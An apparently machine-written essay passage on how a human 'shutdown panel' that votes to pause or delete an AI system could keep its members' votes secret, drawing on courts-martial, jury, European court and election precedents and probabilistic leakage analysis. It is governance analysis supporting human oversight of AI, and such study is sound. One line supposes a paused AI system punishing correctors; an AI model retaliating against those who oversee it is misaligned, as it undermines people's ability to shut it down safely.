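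As on the earlier panel of five, a higher threshold means more leakage. If five votes were enough to convict, δ would be only 0.02. The military has reasons to make convictions hard to obtain, but a shutdown panel that adopted the same threshold would give up some secrecy.

### The appeal

In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces ruled unanimously that Anderson had no constitutional right to a unanimous verdict. It did not rule separately on whether a defendant can have a panel's vote announced as unanimous. All five judges put their names to the opinion, so their votes are public.

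Anderson relied on *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that the right to a jury trial includes a right to a unanimous verdict. The military court replied that the right to a jury trial has never applied to courts-martial. Service members have a right to an impartial panel, but the judges reasoned that people can be free of bias and still disagree.

Anderson also argued that split verdicts denied him due process. He had to show that the reasons for unanimity were weighty enough to override Congress's choice, and the court found that they were not. Courts-martial had convicted people on split votes for more than two centuries, and defendants had other safeguards, including appeals courts that could review the evidence. The judges counted the secret ballot among these safeguards because it protects junior members from the influence of senior ones.

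Anderson's lawyers said that a split vote was a sign of reasonable doubt. The court answered that the standard applies to each member individually, so one member's doubt does not cancel the others' certainty. It also rejected the claim that service members must have the same rule as civilians, because Congress could reasonably have wanted to save time and to keep improper influence out of deliberations.

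### Secrecy as a shield against rank

The government's lawyers, Payne, Alford and colleagues, had argued at length in *Final Brief on Behalf of the United States* that military rank can make junior members wary of questioning a superior's reasoning. They wrote that if a verdict had to be unanimous, members would have to keep debating until everyone agreed. This would reveal the dissenters, and a senior officer could then press them to change their votes.

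Payne and colleagues gave the example of a panel on which three of the eight members have doubts. Under a unanimity rule, the three might eventually give in. Under the three-fourths rule, they can vote not guilty by written ballot, even if they seemed to agree with the others in discussion, and the defendant is acquitted. Payne and colleagues also cited a 1979 decision in which a Navy court recognized that secrecy protects members from pressure after the trial as well as during it.

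Holland (2006), in *Improving Criminal Jury Verdicts*, urged American states to have juries vote the same way, by secret written ballot, with a supermajority needed to convict and an automatic acquittal otherwise. Holland had spent ten years as a military trial judge and thought that civilian juries too often wear down their dissenters. This is an experienced observer's judgment, not a measurement of how often secret ballots change votes. In its brief, the government criticized Anderson for offering no data on whether split military verdicts were unreliable, but its own claims about pressure relied mainly on court opinions and legal commentary.

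Don Christensen, a former chief prosecutor of the Air Force, found the argument about rank outdated. He told the Air Force Times that the military expects its lowest-ranking members to refuse a four-star general's unlawful order, so it can expect them to hold out against senior colleagues on a panel. He also thought the military could handle retrials when panels failed to agree.

Baker's lawyers objected that the three-fourths rule protects junior dissenters by letting the majority ignore them. They also quoted an Air Force appeals judge, who had written in dissent that the law already forbids commanders to interfere with a panel, and that one protection for defendants is no reason to take away another. Finally, they argued that secrecy hurts defendants who believe the Constitution requires unanimity, because they can't show that a unanimity rule would have changed the verdict without knowing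 whether the vote was split.

The argument about rank would apply most directly to a shutdown panel whose members work for the same agency or company, because scientists and judges from separate institutions have less power over one another's careers. The objection that a majority can ignore its dissenters would apply to both kinds of panel, because a secret ballot lets members dissent safely but doesn't require the majority to consider their views.

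### The law since the ruling

In January 2022, while Anderson's appeal was under way, an Army trial judge ruled in another case that the Constitution required a unanimous verdict. The Army's appeals court rejected that ruling in June (Stars and Stripes, 2023). In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Cassara, Haines and Gant asked the Supreme Court to hear Anderson's case. The Court declined in 2024, and military appeals courts have continued to follow the *Anderson* decision.

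Congress could still change the rule. It last did so in the Military Justice Act of 2016, which raised the share of votes needed for a conviction from two-thirds to three-fourths. Sections 551 to 556 of a House Armed Services Committee print for the fiscal 2027 defense bill deal with military justice, including judge advocates' qualifications and the review of court-martial records, but they do not address the votes needed for a conviction.

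### When a court-martial has to announce unanimity

Death penalty cases are the exception to this secrecy. A 1986 change to the *Manual for Courts-Martial, United States, 1984* (1986) made a unanimous guilty finding a condition for a death sentence. These cases now require twelve members, and if all twelve vote guilty of a capital offense, the panel's president must announce that the vote was unanimous. If nine to eleven vote guilty, the conviction stands but the panel can't impose death.

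If the president does not make the announcement after a conviction, outsiders who know the rule can therefore infer that between one and three members voted not guilty. After a death sentence, everyone knows that all twelve members voted for both guilt and death.

Payne and colleagues conceded that outsiders can be certain of members' votes in these cases, but maintained that the secret ballot still guards against improper influence. Baker's lawyers argued instead that if the military can give up secrecy when a life is at stake, secrecy can't be essential in lesser cases.

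A rule like the one for capital cases could expose how members of a shutdown panel voted. Suppose a panel could pause an AI system by majority vote but needed a unanimous vote to delete it permanently. A decision to delete would reveal every member's vote, and it is probably the decision that would anger the developer most.

### American juries

In a civilian criminal trial in the United States, a conviction for a serious offense reveals how every juror voted, because the verdict must be unanimous. Under the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, if either side asks, the judge must also poll the jurors one by one in open court on whether they agree with the verdict. If any juror disagrees, the judge can send the jury back to deliberate or declare a mistrial.

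Polling gives jurors who gave in to their colleagues a last chance to say so. But it also makes all jurors declare their votes in front of anyone who has threatened or bribed them, so that person can confirm how they voted. The *Rules for Courts-Martial* prohibit polling, and a shutdown panel should too.

A jury that can't agree gets more privacy. In *Brasfield v. United States* (1926), a federal judge asked a deadlocked jury how it was divided. The foreman answered nine to three but didn't say which side had the majority. The jury later convicted, and the Supreme Court reversed the convictions because such a question tends to coerce jurors. Federal judges therefore may not ask how a jury is divided, though some states let judges ask for the numbers.

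The foreman's answer would have told an outsider very little about any one juror. But once the judge knows that three jurors are holding up a verdict, any instruction to keep deliberating puts pressure on those three. The same could happen if a minister or company chair asked a shutdown panel how close it was to a decision. A panel could refuse all such questions until it had finished voting.

If a federal jury stays deadlocked, the mistrial reveals only that the jurors disagreed. Their individual votes often become known later, since American jurors are generally free to discuss their deliberations with reporters after the trial.

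Federal judges can also withhold jurors' names in dangerous cases, as one did in the 1977 trial of the New York drug dealer Leroy "Nicky" Barnes. A unanimous verdict then reveals how twelve people voted but not who they are. But the defendant can still see their faces, and a corrector from a small group of experts would be much easier to recognize than a juror chosen from a large city. Jurors also normally decide only one case, whereas members of a standing panel would stay on and could still be threatened.

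### Majority verdicts in England

English juries normally have twelve members, and ten can be enough for a verdict. Under section 17 of the Juries Act 1974, the Crown Court can't accept a majority conviction unless the foreman states in open court how many jurors agreed and how many dissented. The Act doesn't require this for an acquittal, and in practice the court doesn't ask. This protects acquitted defendants by keeping the public from learning that one or two jurors thought them guilty.

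An outsider can therefore tell an 11–1 or 10–2 conviction from a unanimous one, but may be unable to tell whether an acquittal was unanimous. At least ten of the twelve jurors must still have voted to acquit, so someone with no information about individual jurors can be at least 83% sure that any particular juror did.

The timing of an acquittal can also reveal that it was unanimous. The judge first asks for a unanimous verdict and can accept a majority only after the jury has deliberated for at least two hours. The judge tells the jury about this change in open court, so everyone knows that any acquittal before the announcement was unanimous. A shutdown panel that tried for consensus before settling for a majority would have the same problem if it announced when it switched.

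The English rule exists for the defendant's benefit, and a shutdown panel that copied it would protect the wrong members from an angry developer. Publishing the margin after a shutdown, but not after a decision to leave the system running, would expose the members who had voted against the developer's interests.

A more useful English rule, in the Juries Act, makes it a crime to disclose how jurors voted during their deliberations, with limited exceptions. A similar law for correctors would discourage a lone dissenter from revealing the other members' votes. It would do less to stop someone already being threatened with violence.

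### Courts that issue a single judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes neither votes nor dissenting opinions. Its judges deliberate in secret and decide by majority. The court then issues one judgment naming all the judges who took part, so readers cannot tell a 5–0 decision from a 3–2 decision.

An outsider can infer only that a majority supported the result. If each judge voted by coin toss, the probability that a given judge supported it would be 75% in a chamber of three and 60% in the Grand Chamber of fifteen.

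This secrecy matters because the judges serve six-year terms, and reappointment depends on national governments. A government that loses a case can't tell whether the judge it nominated voted against it. Secrecy would protect a corrector who hoped for another term in the same way. But the judges know one another's positions, so the system depends on all of them keeping quiet. The public also can't check the count.

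Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gives its judges more choice about what to reveal. Its main decision-making bodies are two senates of eight judges each. By statute, a senate may publish the vote count without saying who was on which side, and a judge who disagrees may publish a signed separate opinion. If a senate announces an 8–0 vote, it reveals how all eight judges voted.

Separate opinions can also help outsiders infer how individual judges voted in a split decision. Suppose a senate announces a 6–2 decision and only one judge publishes a dissent from the result. The other dissenter is one of the remaining seven, so the probability that each of them voted with the majority rises from 75% to 86%. If both dissenters publish, outsiders know every vote. To hide its members' votes, a shutdown panel would therefore have to restrict signed dissents as well as tallies.

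This exposure is less risky for German constitutional judges because they serve a single term of up to twelve years and can't be reappointed. Giving correctors one fixed term would likewise prevent a government from punishing them by refusing to reappoint them, but it wouldn't protect them from threats by criminals.

The German court also has chambers of three judges, which handle most constitutional complaints. The statute requires their decisions to be unanimous, so every chamber decision reveals how all three judges voted, even though the court publishes no tally. A shutdown panel would reveal its members' votes in the same way if it let three members act for it in an emergency and required all three to agree.

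## What each protection costs in legitimacy

The Court of Justice of the European Union expects governments to obey its rulings without knowing how many judges supported them. A shutdown panel that hid its votes would expect the same of an AI system's developer and of people who relied on the system.

*Legitimacy* here means people's willingness to accept a decision they dislike. Researchers who study courts use the word similarly. In *Losing but Accepting*, Gibson, Lodge and Woodson discuss whether a court's legitimacy can lead people to change their minds about an issue, or at least to accept a ruling they disagree with.

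*Accountability* means that others can make correctors explain their decisions and can replace those who decide badly. A panel also needs proof that it counted its votes correctly, and it needs others to comply with its decisions. It can have any one of these three without the others. Governments generally obey the EU court, but outsiders can't check its count or hold any judge responsible for a vote. A shutdown panel could prove its count and still face a developer that refused to comply.

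### Whether unanimity makes a ruling easier to accept

Many American judges have assumed that a court protects its legitimacy by appearing united. When John Marshall became chief justice in 1801, he replaced the justices' separate opinions with a single opinion for the whole Supreme Court. Ulman (2025), writing in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, notes that this norm of consensus lasted 140 years and suggests that promoting consensus could help the Court fend off attacks on its legitimacy.

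*Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (Salamone, 2014) gives other examples. In 1954 Chief Justice Earl Warren negotiated a unanimous opinion against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* because he feared that a divided court would feed public resistance. Four years later the appeals judge Learned Hand wrote that when judges disagree, people realize that even the best qualified are unsure of the answer, and feel free to ignore the ruling if they don't expect to get caught.

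*Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* (Bentsen 2019) reviews tests of this belief, which have had mixed results. In 1987 Thomas Marshall compared opinion polls from before and after 18 Supreme Court rulings and found that unanimity made no significant difference, but only two of the rulings were unanimous. In 2009 Zink, Spriggs and Scott showed people mock newspaper articles about Supreme Court decisions that were either unanimous or decided by a bare majority. The unanimous decisions won more support on both controversial and obscure issues, even among people who disagreed with the outcome.

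Salamone tested unanimous, 8–1 and 5–4 votes separately and got a different result. On the issue people felt most strongly about, the size of the majority made no difference. In a case about privacy at work, opponents of the ruling accepted it more readily when the justices were divided, apparently because they took a dissent as a sign that the court had heard both sides. Large majorities increased acceptance only in a dispute few people cared about.

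Bentsen's own experiment is the closest match to a shutdown panel of five, because Norway's Supreme Court usually decides cases in panels of five. In late 2016, 1,085 Norwegians read about three imaginary rulings. Bentsen told some of them that the vote was unanimous, others that it was 3–2, and the rest nothing about it. One ruling concerned whether immigrant children could stay in Norway if the state deported their parents. Compared with hearing nothing about the vote, hearing that it was 3–2 raised acceptance of that ruling by 9%. Hearing that it was unanimous raised acceptance by 5%, which could have been chance. On the two less heated issues, neither vote made a significant difference.

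People who heard nothing about the vote were in the same position as a public that learns only a panel's outcome. In another Salamone experiment, which The New York Times reported in 2014, people who knew only that the US Supreme Court had ruled disagreed with the decision at about the same rate as people who knew how the justices had split. These results suggest that a panel would lose little public acceptance by hiding a unanimous vote, and might lose more by hiding a split one. *No Shelter in Unanimity* (2026), which draws on three newer experiments, also stresses the limits of what consensus can do for the Court's legitimacy.

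Those experiments were about courts that people already had opinions about. Among Norwegians who disagreed with the ruling on immigrant children, Bentsen found that acceptance was almost 50% higher among those who held the court in the highest regard than among those who thought very little of it. A new shutdown panel would not yet have a reputation, so people might pay more attention to its votes.

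### Whether governments obey split rulings

A developer with a profitable system to protect has more reason to resist a decision than someone answering a survey does. The best evidence on resistance comes from international courts, which depend on governments to carry out their rulings.

The political scientist Daniel Naurin, in The Loop's *The dilemma of dissent*, argues that courts can have good reasons to keep their disagreements private. He and Øyvind Stiansen examined whether governments complied with 1,272 orders by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, such as orders to pay compensation or change a law. After adjusting for the type of order and for signs of how strongly the government had resisted the case, they estimated a 56% chance of full compliance if the order was unanimous and 24% if a judge had dissented. At the European Court of Human Rights, they found that governments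 took about five months longer to carry out a judgment if at least one judge had sided with them, and about eight months longer if three of seven had. The typical judgment took a little over four years to carry out.

A controversial case may divide the judges and provoke the government, so the dissent may not have caused the resistance. Only 80 of the Inter-American orders had a dissent, and a fairly weak unmeasured factor could explain the result. Both courts publish their votes, so the study can't show how governments would respond if dissents were hidden.

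If the finding carries over, a published 3–2 vote would help a developer fighting a shutdown order, because its lawyers could quote the dissenters. Hiding the tally would take away that argument. But after a 5–0 vote, the panel would also lose its best answer to a developer that called the decision doubtful.

### Detailed results and trust in the count

An experiment during Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election provides evidence that protecting a count can improve trust in government. Researchers photographed vote totals at randomly chosen polling centers to check whether officials changed the numbers when adding them up. The study covered 471 centers, according to J-PAL's *Election Fraud and Government Legitimacy in Afghanistan*. In an abstract reproduced in The American Prospect, Michael Callen and James Long report that the monitoring reduced votes for the candidate most likely to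 be buying them by 25%, and reduced theft of election materials by about 60%.

*Election Fairness and Government Legitimacy in Afghanistan* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2019) found that the monitoring improved several survey measures of public attitudes, including whether people considered Afghanistan a democracy and whether they would report insurgents to the security forces. The experiment tested a program that reduced fraud, so it doesn't show that publishing detailed results would build trust by itself. People's answers about cooperating may also differ from what they would do.

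After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, the electoral council announced that Nicolás Maduro had won with about 51% of the vote but did not publish results by polling station. Opposition witnesses had collected printed tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, and the opposition posted them online. The sheets showed its candidate, Edmundo González, with about two-thirds of the vote. A panel of UN election experts knew of no precedent in modern democratic elections for announcing a winner without publishing detailed results.

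The tally sheets were useful evidence because people outside the government held copies. A tally published by a shutdown panel would prove much less. If a dishonest teller announced a 3–2 vote for shutdown as a 2–3 defeat, each corrector would see a result consistent with their own vote. The correctors would discover the fraud only if the three who voted yes told each other how they had voted. Witnesses at the count could prevent this, but they would learn the tally. A panel therefore needs some way to prove its result whether or not it publishes the numbers.

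### Responsibility on a larger panel

A larger panel can still publish an exact tally and let witnesses check the count, so adding members doesn't weaken the proof of the result. A larger panel can also include more kinds of people, which might make its decisions easier to accept. The experiments on unanimity did not test whether larger panels have this effect, because they varied how the judges split, not the size of the court.

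The tally would almost always show some dissent. If each member of a 65-person panel were 90% likely to vote yes, the panel would be unanimous in about one decision in 1,000, and a typical result would be 59–6. A developer could nearly always find a dissenter to quote, although six dissenters out of 65 would be less useful to it than two out of five.

Each member would also feel less responsible for the result. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students overheard what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people were listening. Unlike the students, correctors have a formal duty to vote, but on a large panel they would have a similar reason to leave the hard work to others. Since one vote would rarely decide the outcome, a busy member might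 reasonably skip some of the evidence.

Members of a larger panel would also be harder to hold to account. After a bad decision, a legislature could question all five members of a five-person panel at one hearing. It could hardly do that with 65, and each could say their own vote had made no difference.

### False votes in an official count

Dummy ballots can make a unanimous vote look split. If a panel of five adds four dummy ballots decided by fair coin tosses, this will happen to 15 out of 16 unanimous votes. A developer resisting a shutdown could then point to opposition that never existed. When correctors did disagree, nobody could tell their votes from the coin tosses, so a real dissent would be less persuasive.

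Close votes would be harder to defend. The panel might have to explain why it switched off a system when the official count was 4–5. Unlike North Carolina's election officials, it would have no certified totals to cite.

The panel could answer a charge of fraud by separately proving the true outcome. But people would then have little use for the padded count, which would still leak information about how members voted.

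### What the public loses when a panel hides its tally

A unanimous vote can be strong evidence that a shutdown was necessary. Suppose a system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each of five correctors independently judges it correctly 80% of the time. A 5–0 vote for shutdown makes it 99.9% likely that the system is dangerous, but a 3–2 vote makes it only 80% likely. If the panel announces only the shutdown, outsiders can put the probability of danger at 94%, whatever the tally was. A legislature deciding whether to let the developer restart the system couldn't tell a unanimous vote from a narrow one.

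Hiding the tally also removes the record of dissent. *Reasoned Votes of the Members of the IACHR* (2026), by the human rights organization Due Process of Law Foundation, concerns the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. It argues that dissenting opinions make a court more accountable to the people its decisions affect and help prevent sudden, unreasonable changes, but it also considers the problems that too much dissent and publicity can cause. Salamone recounts that Thomas Jefferson, also concerned about accountability, criticized Marshall's single opinions and wanted each justice to write separately so that Congress could watch them individually.

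If a shutdown turned out to be a mistake, whoever appointed the panel would want to know which correctors had opposed it. With a hidden tally, they would have to replace all five correctors or none. A record of individual votes would let them reward good judgment, but it would also let them punish correctors who had defied them.

Keeping the tally secret can make it easier for panel members to disagree during the vote. A panel that publishes its tally has a reason to press dissenters to join the majority so that it looks united, and secrecy removes that reason. Charles Evans Hughes, who later became chief justice, warned in 1928 against unanimity that is "merely formal" and conceals strong disagreements.

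A panel could also have its staff write the best case against every decision, including unanimous ones, and publish it with the panel's reasons. Since the panel would always do this, the document would reveal nothing about the vote. It might also reassure the losing side that the panel had considered their arguments, which is how Salamone and Bentsen explain why a dissent can increase acceptance. But readers might dismiss it as an exercise, because no corrector would have to endorse it.

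### When agreement is a warning sign

Unanimity can also mean that something has gone wrong. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, illustrate this with a police line-up. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also suppose that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

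The first three matching identifications make guilt more likely, but each further match makes it less likely, because so many fallible witnesses would rarely agree in a fair line-up. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

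Under an ancient Jewish law that fits this reasoning, the defendant in most capital cases went free if all 23 Sanhedrin judges hearing the case voted to convict. Gunn and colleagues calculate that this rule would have substantially reduced the risk of condemning an innocent person. They caution that their exact figures are unlikely to be right, because judges who talk to one another don't reach independent verdicts.

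On a shutdown panel, the hidden fault could be coercion. The same five correctors are each right 80% of the time, but suppose there is a 5% chance that a coercer has frightened all of them into voting against shutdown. The next table shows the probability that the system is dangerous after the panel decides to leave it running.

| What the panel publishes | Chance that the system is dangerous, if coercion is impossible | The same, with a 5% chance of coercion |
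|---|---|---|
| 0–5 against shutdown | 0.1% | 12% |
| 1–4 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2–3 | 20% | 20% |
| Only that the system will keep running | 6% | 10% |

Once coercion is possible, a 1–4 vote against shutdown is more reassuring than a 0–5 vote. After a 0–5 vote, the chance that the coercer has frightened the panel rises from 5% to 24%, which might be enough to justify an investigation. If the panel publishes only its outcome, a decision to leave the system running raises that chance to just 10%, and every such decision looks equally suspicious.

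Unanimity is an unreliable sign of coercion. If each corrector were right 90% of the time, honest panels would be unanimous more often, and a 0–5 vote would raise the chance of coercion to only 15%. Correctors who have discussed the same evidence will agree even more often. A coercer who knew that unanimity would attract attention could also order one of the five to vote for shutdown. Unanimity is therefore a reason to question the correctors in private. Overturning their decision, as the Sanhedrin's rule would require, would make little sense in a clear emergency.

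### Releasing the tally later

A panel could announce its outcome immediately and publish the tally years later, as the Federal Reserve does with its transcripts. Historians and legislators could then study how the panel voted. But the tally would come too late for anyone deciding whether to restart the system or reappoint a corrector.

A tally published late reveals just as much, so delay protects correctors only because the coercer may have lost interest, power or the ability to find them by then.

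The corrector in the earlier example gave in to a threatened loss of $100,000 when the other members were each 90% likely to vote yes. With a delay, that corrector would vote for shutdown if they thought the chance of the coercer still carrying out the threat was below about 68%. If the threat were violence that the corrector would pay $5 million to avoid, even a 2% chance would make them obey.

Delaying publication should work better against bribery than against retaliation, because a corrector would have to trust the briber to pay years later. An AI system the panel had permanently shut down could not punish anyone by then, but a paused system might, and a hostile state could easily wait five years.

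Because old votes help a coercer predict new ones, the panel would also have to wait until everyone who took part in a vote had left.

### Sealed records and an auditor

An independent auditor could examine a sealed record of each tally and interview correctors about threats. The auditor could then investigate a suspicious 0–5 vote without announcing it publicly. This would provide some accountability, but the public would have to trust the auditor's judgment.

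The auditor would learn every vote after a unanimous result, which would give people a reason to threaten the auditor too. The panel could divide the key to the record among three auditors so that opening it required any two of them. One frightened or bribed auditor could then reveal nothing from an unopened record, but once two had opened it, either could reveal the votes.

The auditor's behavior can leak information too. Suppose the auditor publicly investigates every unanimous vote and a random 20% of the others. On the panel whose members are each 90% likely to vote yes, news of an investigation would raise the chance that the vote was unanimous from 59% to 88%. An auditor who examined every vote would reveal nothing by doing so, and could ask the same questions each time.

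Auditors could publish summaries covering many votes. If a summary said that 12 of the last 20 votes were unanimous, an outsider with no other information would put the chance that any particular one was unanimous at 60%, close to what they would have guessed for this panel anyway. But if it said all 20 were unanimous, it would reveal how every member voted. The auditor would need to decide in advance what the summary could contain, and might have to leave out the number of unanimous votes.

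### Publication rules and cryptographic proof

After a 5–0 vote, a panel under attack would be tempted to announce that the vote was unanimous. A rule set before any vote can forbid this and prevent officials from releasing only the tallies that suit them. The rule itself reveals nothing if the panel always publishes the same kind of information.

A single exception could affect later votes. If people came to expect the panel to say when a shutdown vote was unanimous, they would conclude from its silence that at least one corrector had dissented, and a developer could start looking for the dissenter. On the panel at 90%, the posterior probability that a given member voted yes would then be 76%, compared with 90.4% if the panel never disclosed whether votes were unanimous.

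Fixed rules also help people who dislike a decision accept that the panel didn't change its procedure to get the result it wanted. The rules can't show that the panel counted the votes correctly, but a cryptographic proof can do so without revealing anything beyond the outcome, unless the encryption fails or the people with the key collude.

The proof may not convince someone who can't understand it. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. The ruling concerned voting machines in a public election, but a developer's customers could raise the same objection to a shutdown. Independent experts could check the proof for them, but the customers would then have to trust the experts.

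Cryptography also creates new ways for a vote to fail. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun its leadership election in 2025 because one of its three trustees lost part of the key needed to open the result. An association can vote again a few weeks later, but a shutdown panel might have only hours. The panel would need spare key holders, or a rule that let some key holders open the result without the others.

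None of these measures fully restores what the public loses. A proof doesn't show whether the case for shutdown was overwhelming, and an auditor can't tell the public that a vote was unanimous without revealing how each corrector voted. The table compares the three protections, assuming the larger panel publishes its exact tally.

| Protection | Acceptance by people who dislike the decision | Accountability | Proof that the count was right |
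|---|---|---|---|
| Larger panel | May improve if more groups have members on the panel, but nearly every tally shows some dissent | Weaker, because members share responsibility with many others | No loss, since witnesses can check an ordinary count |
| Dummy ballots | Probably lower, because the count can invent dissent or show the wrong winner | Weaker, because nobody can tell real dissents from coin tosses | The padded count proves little, so the panel must prove the outcome separately |
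| Hiding unanimity by publishing only the outcome | Little change in surveys; a resisting developer has no dissent to quote, but the panel can't point to a 5–0 vote | Weakest at the time of the decision; an auditor or delayed release restores part of it | Requires a cryptographic proof or trusted witnesses |
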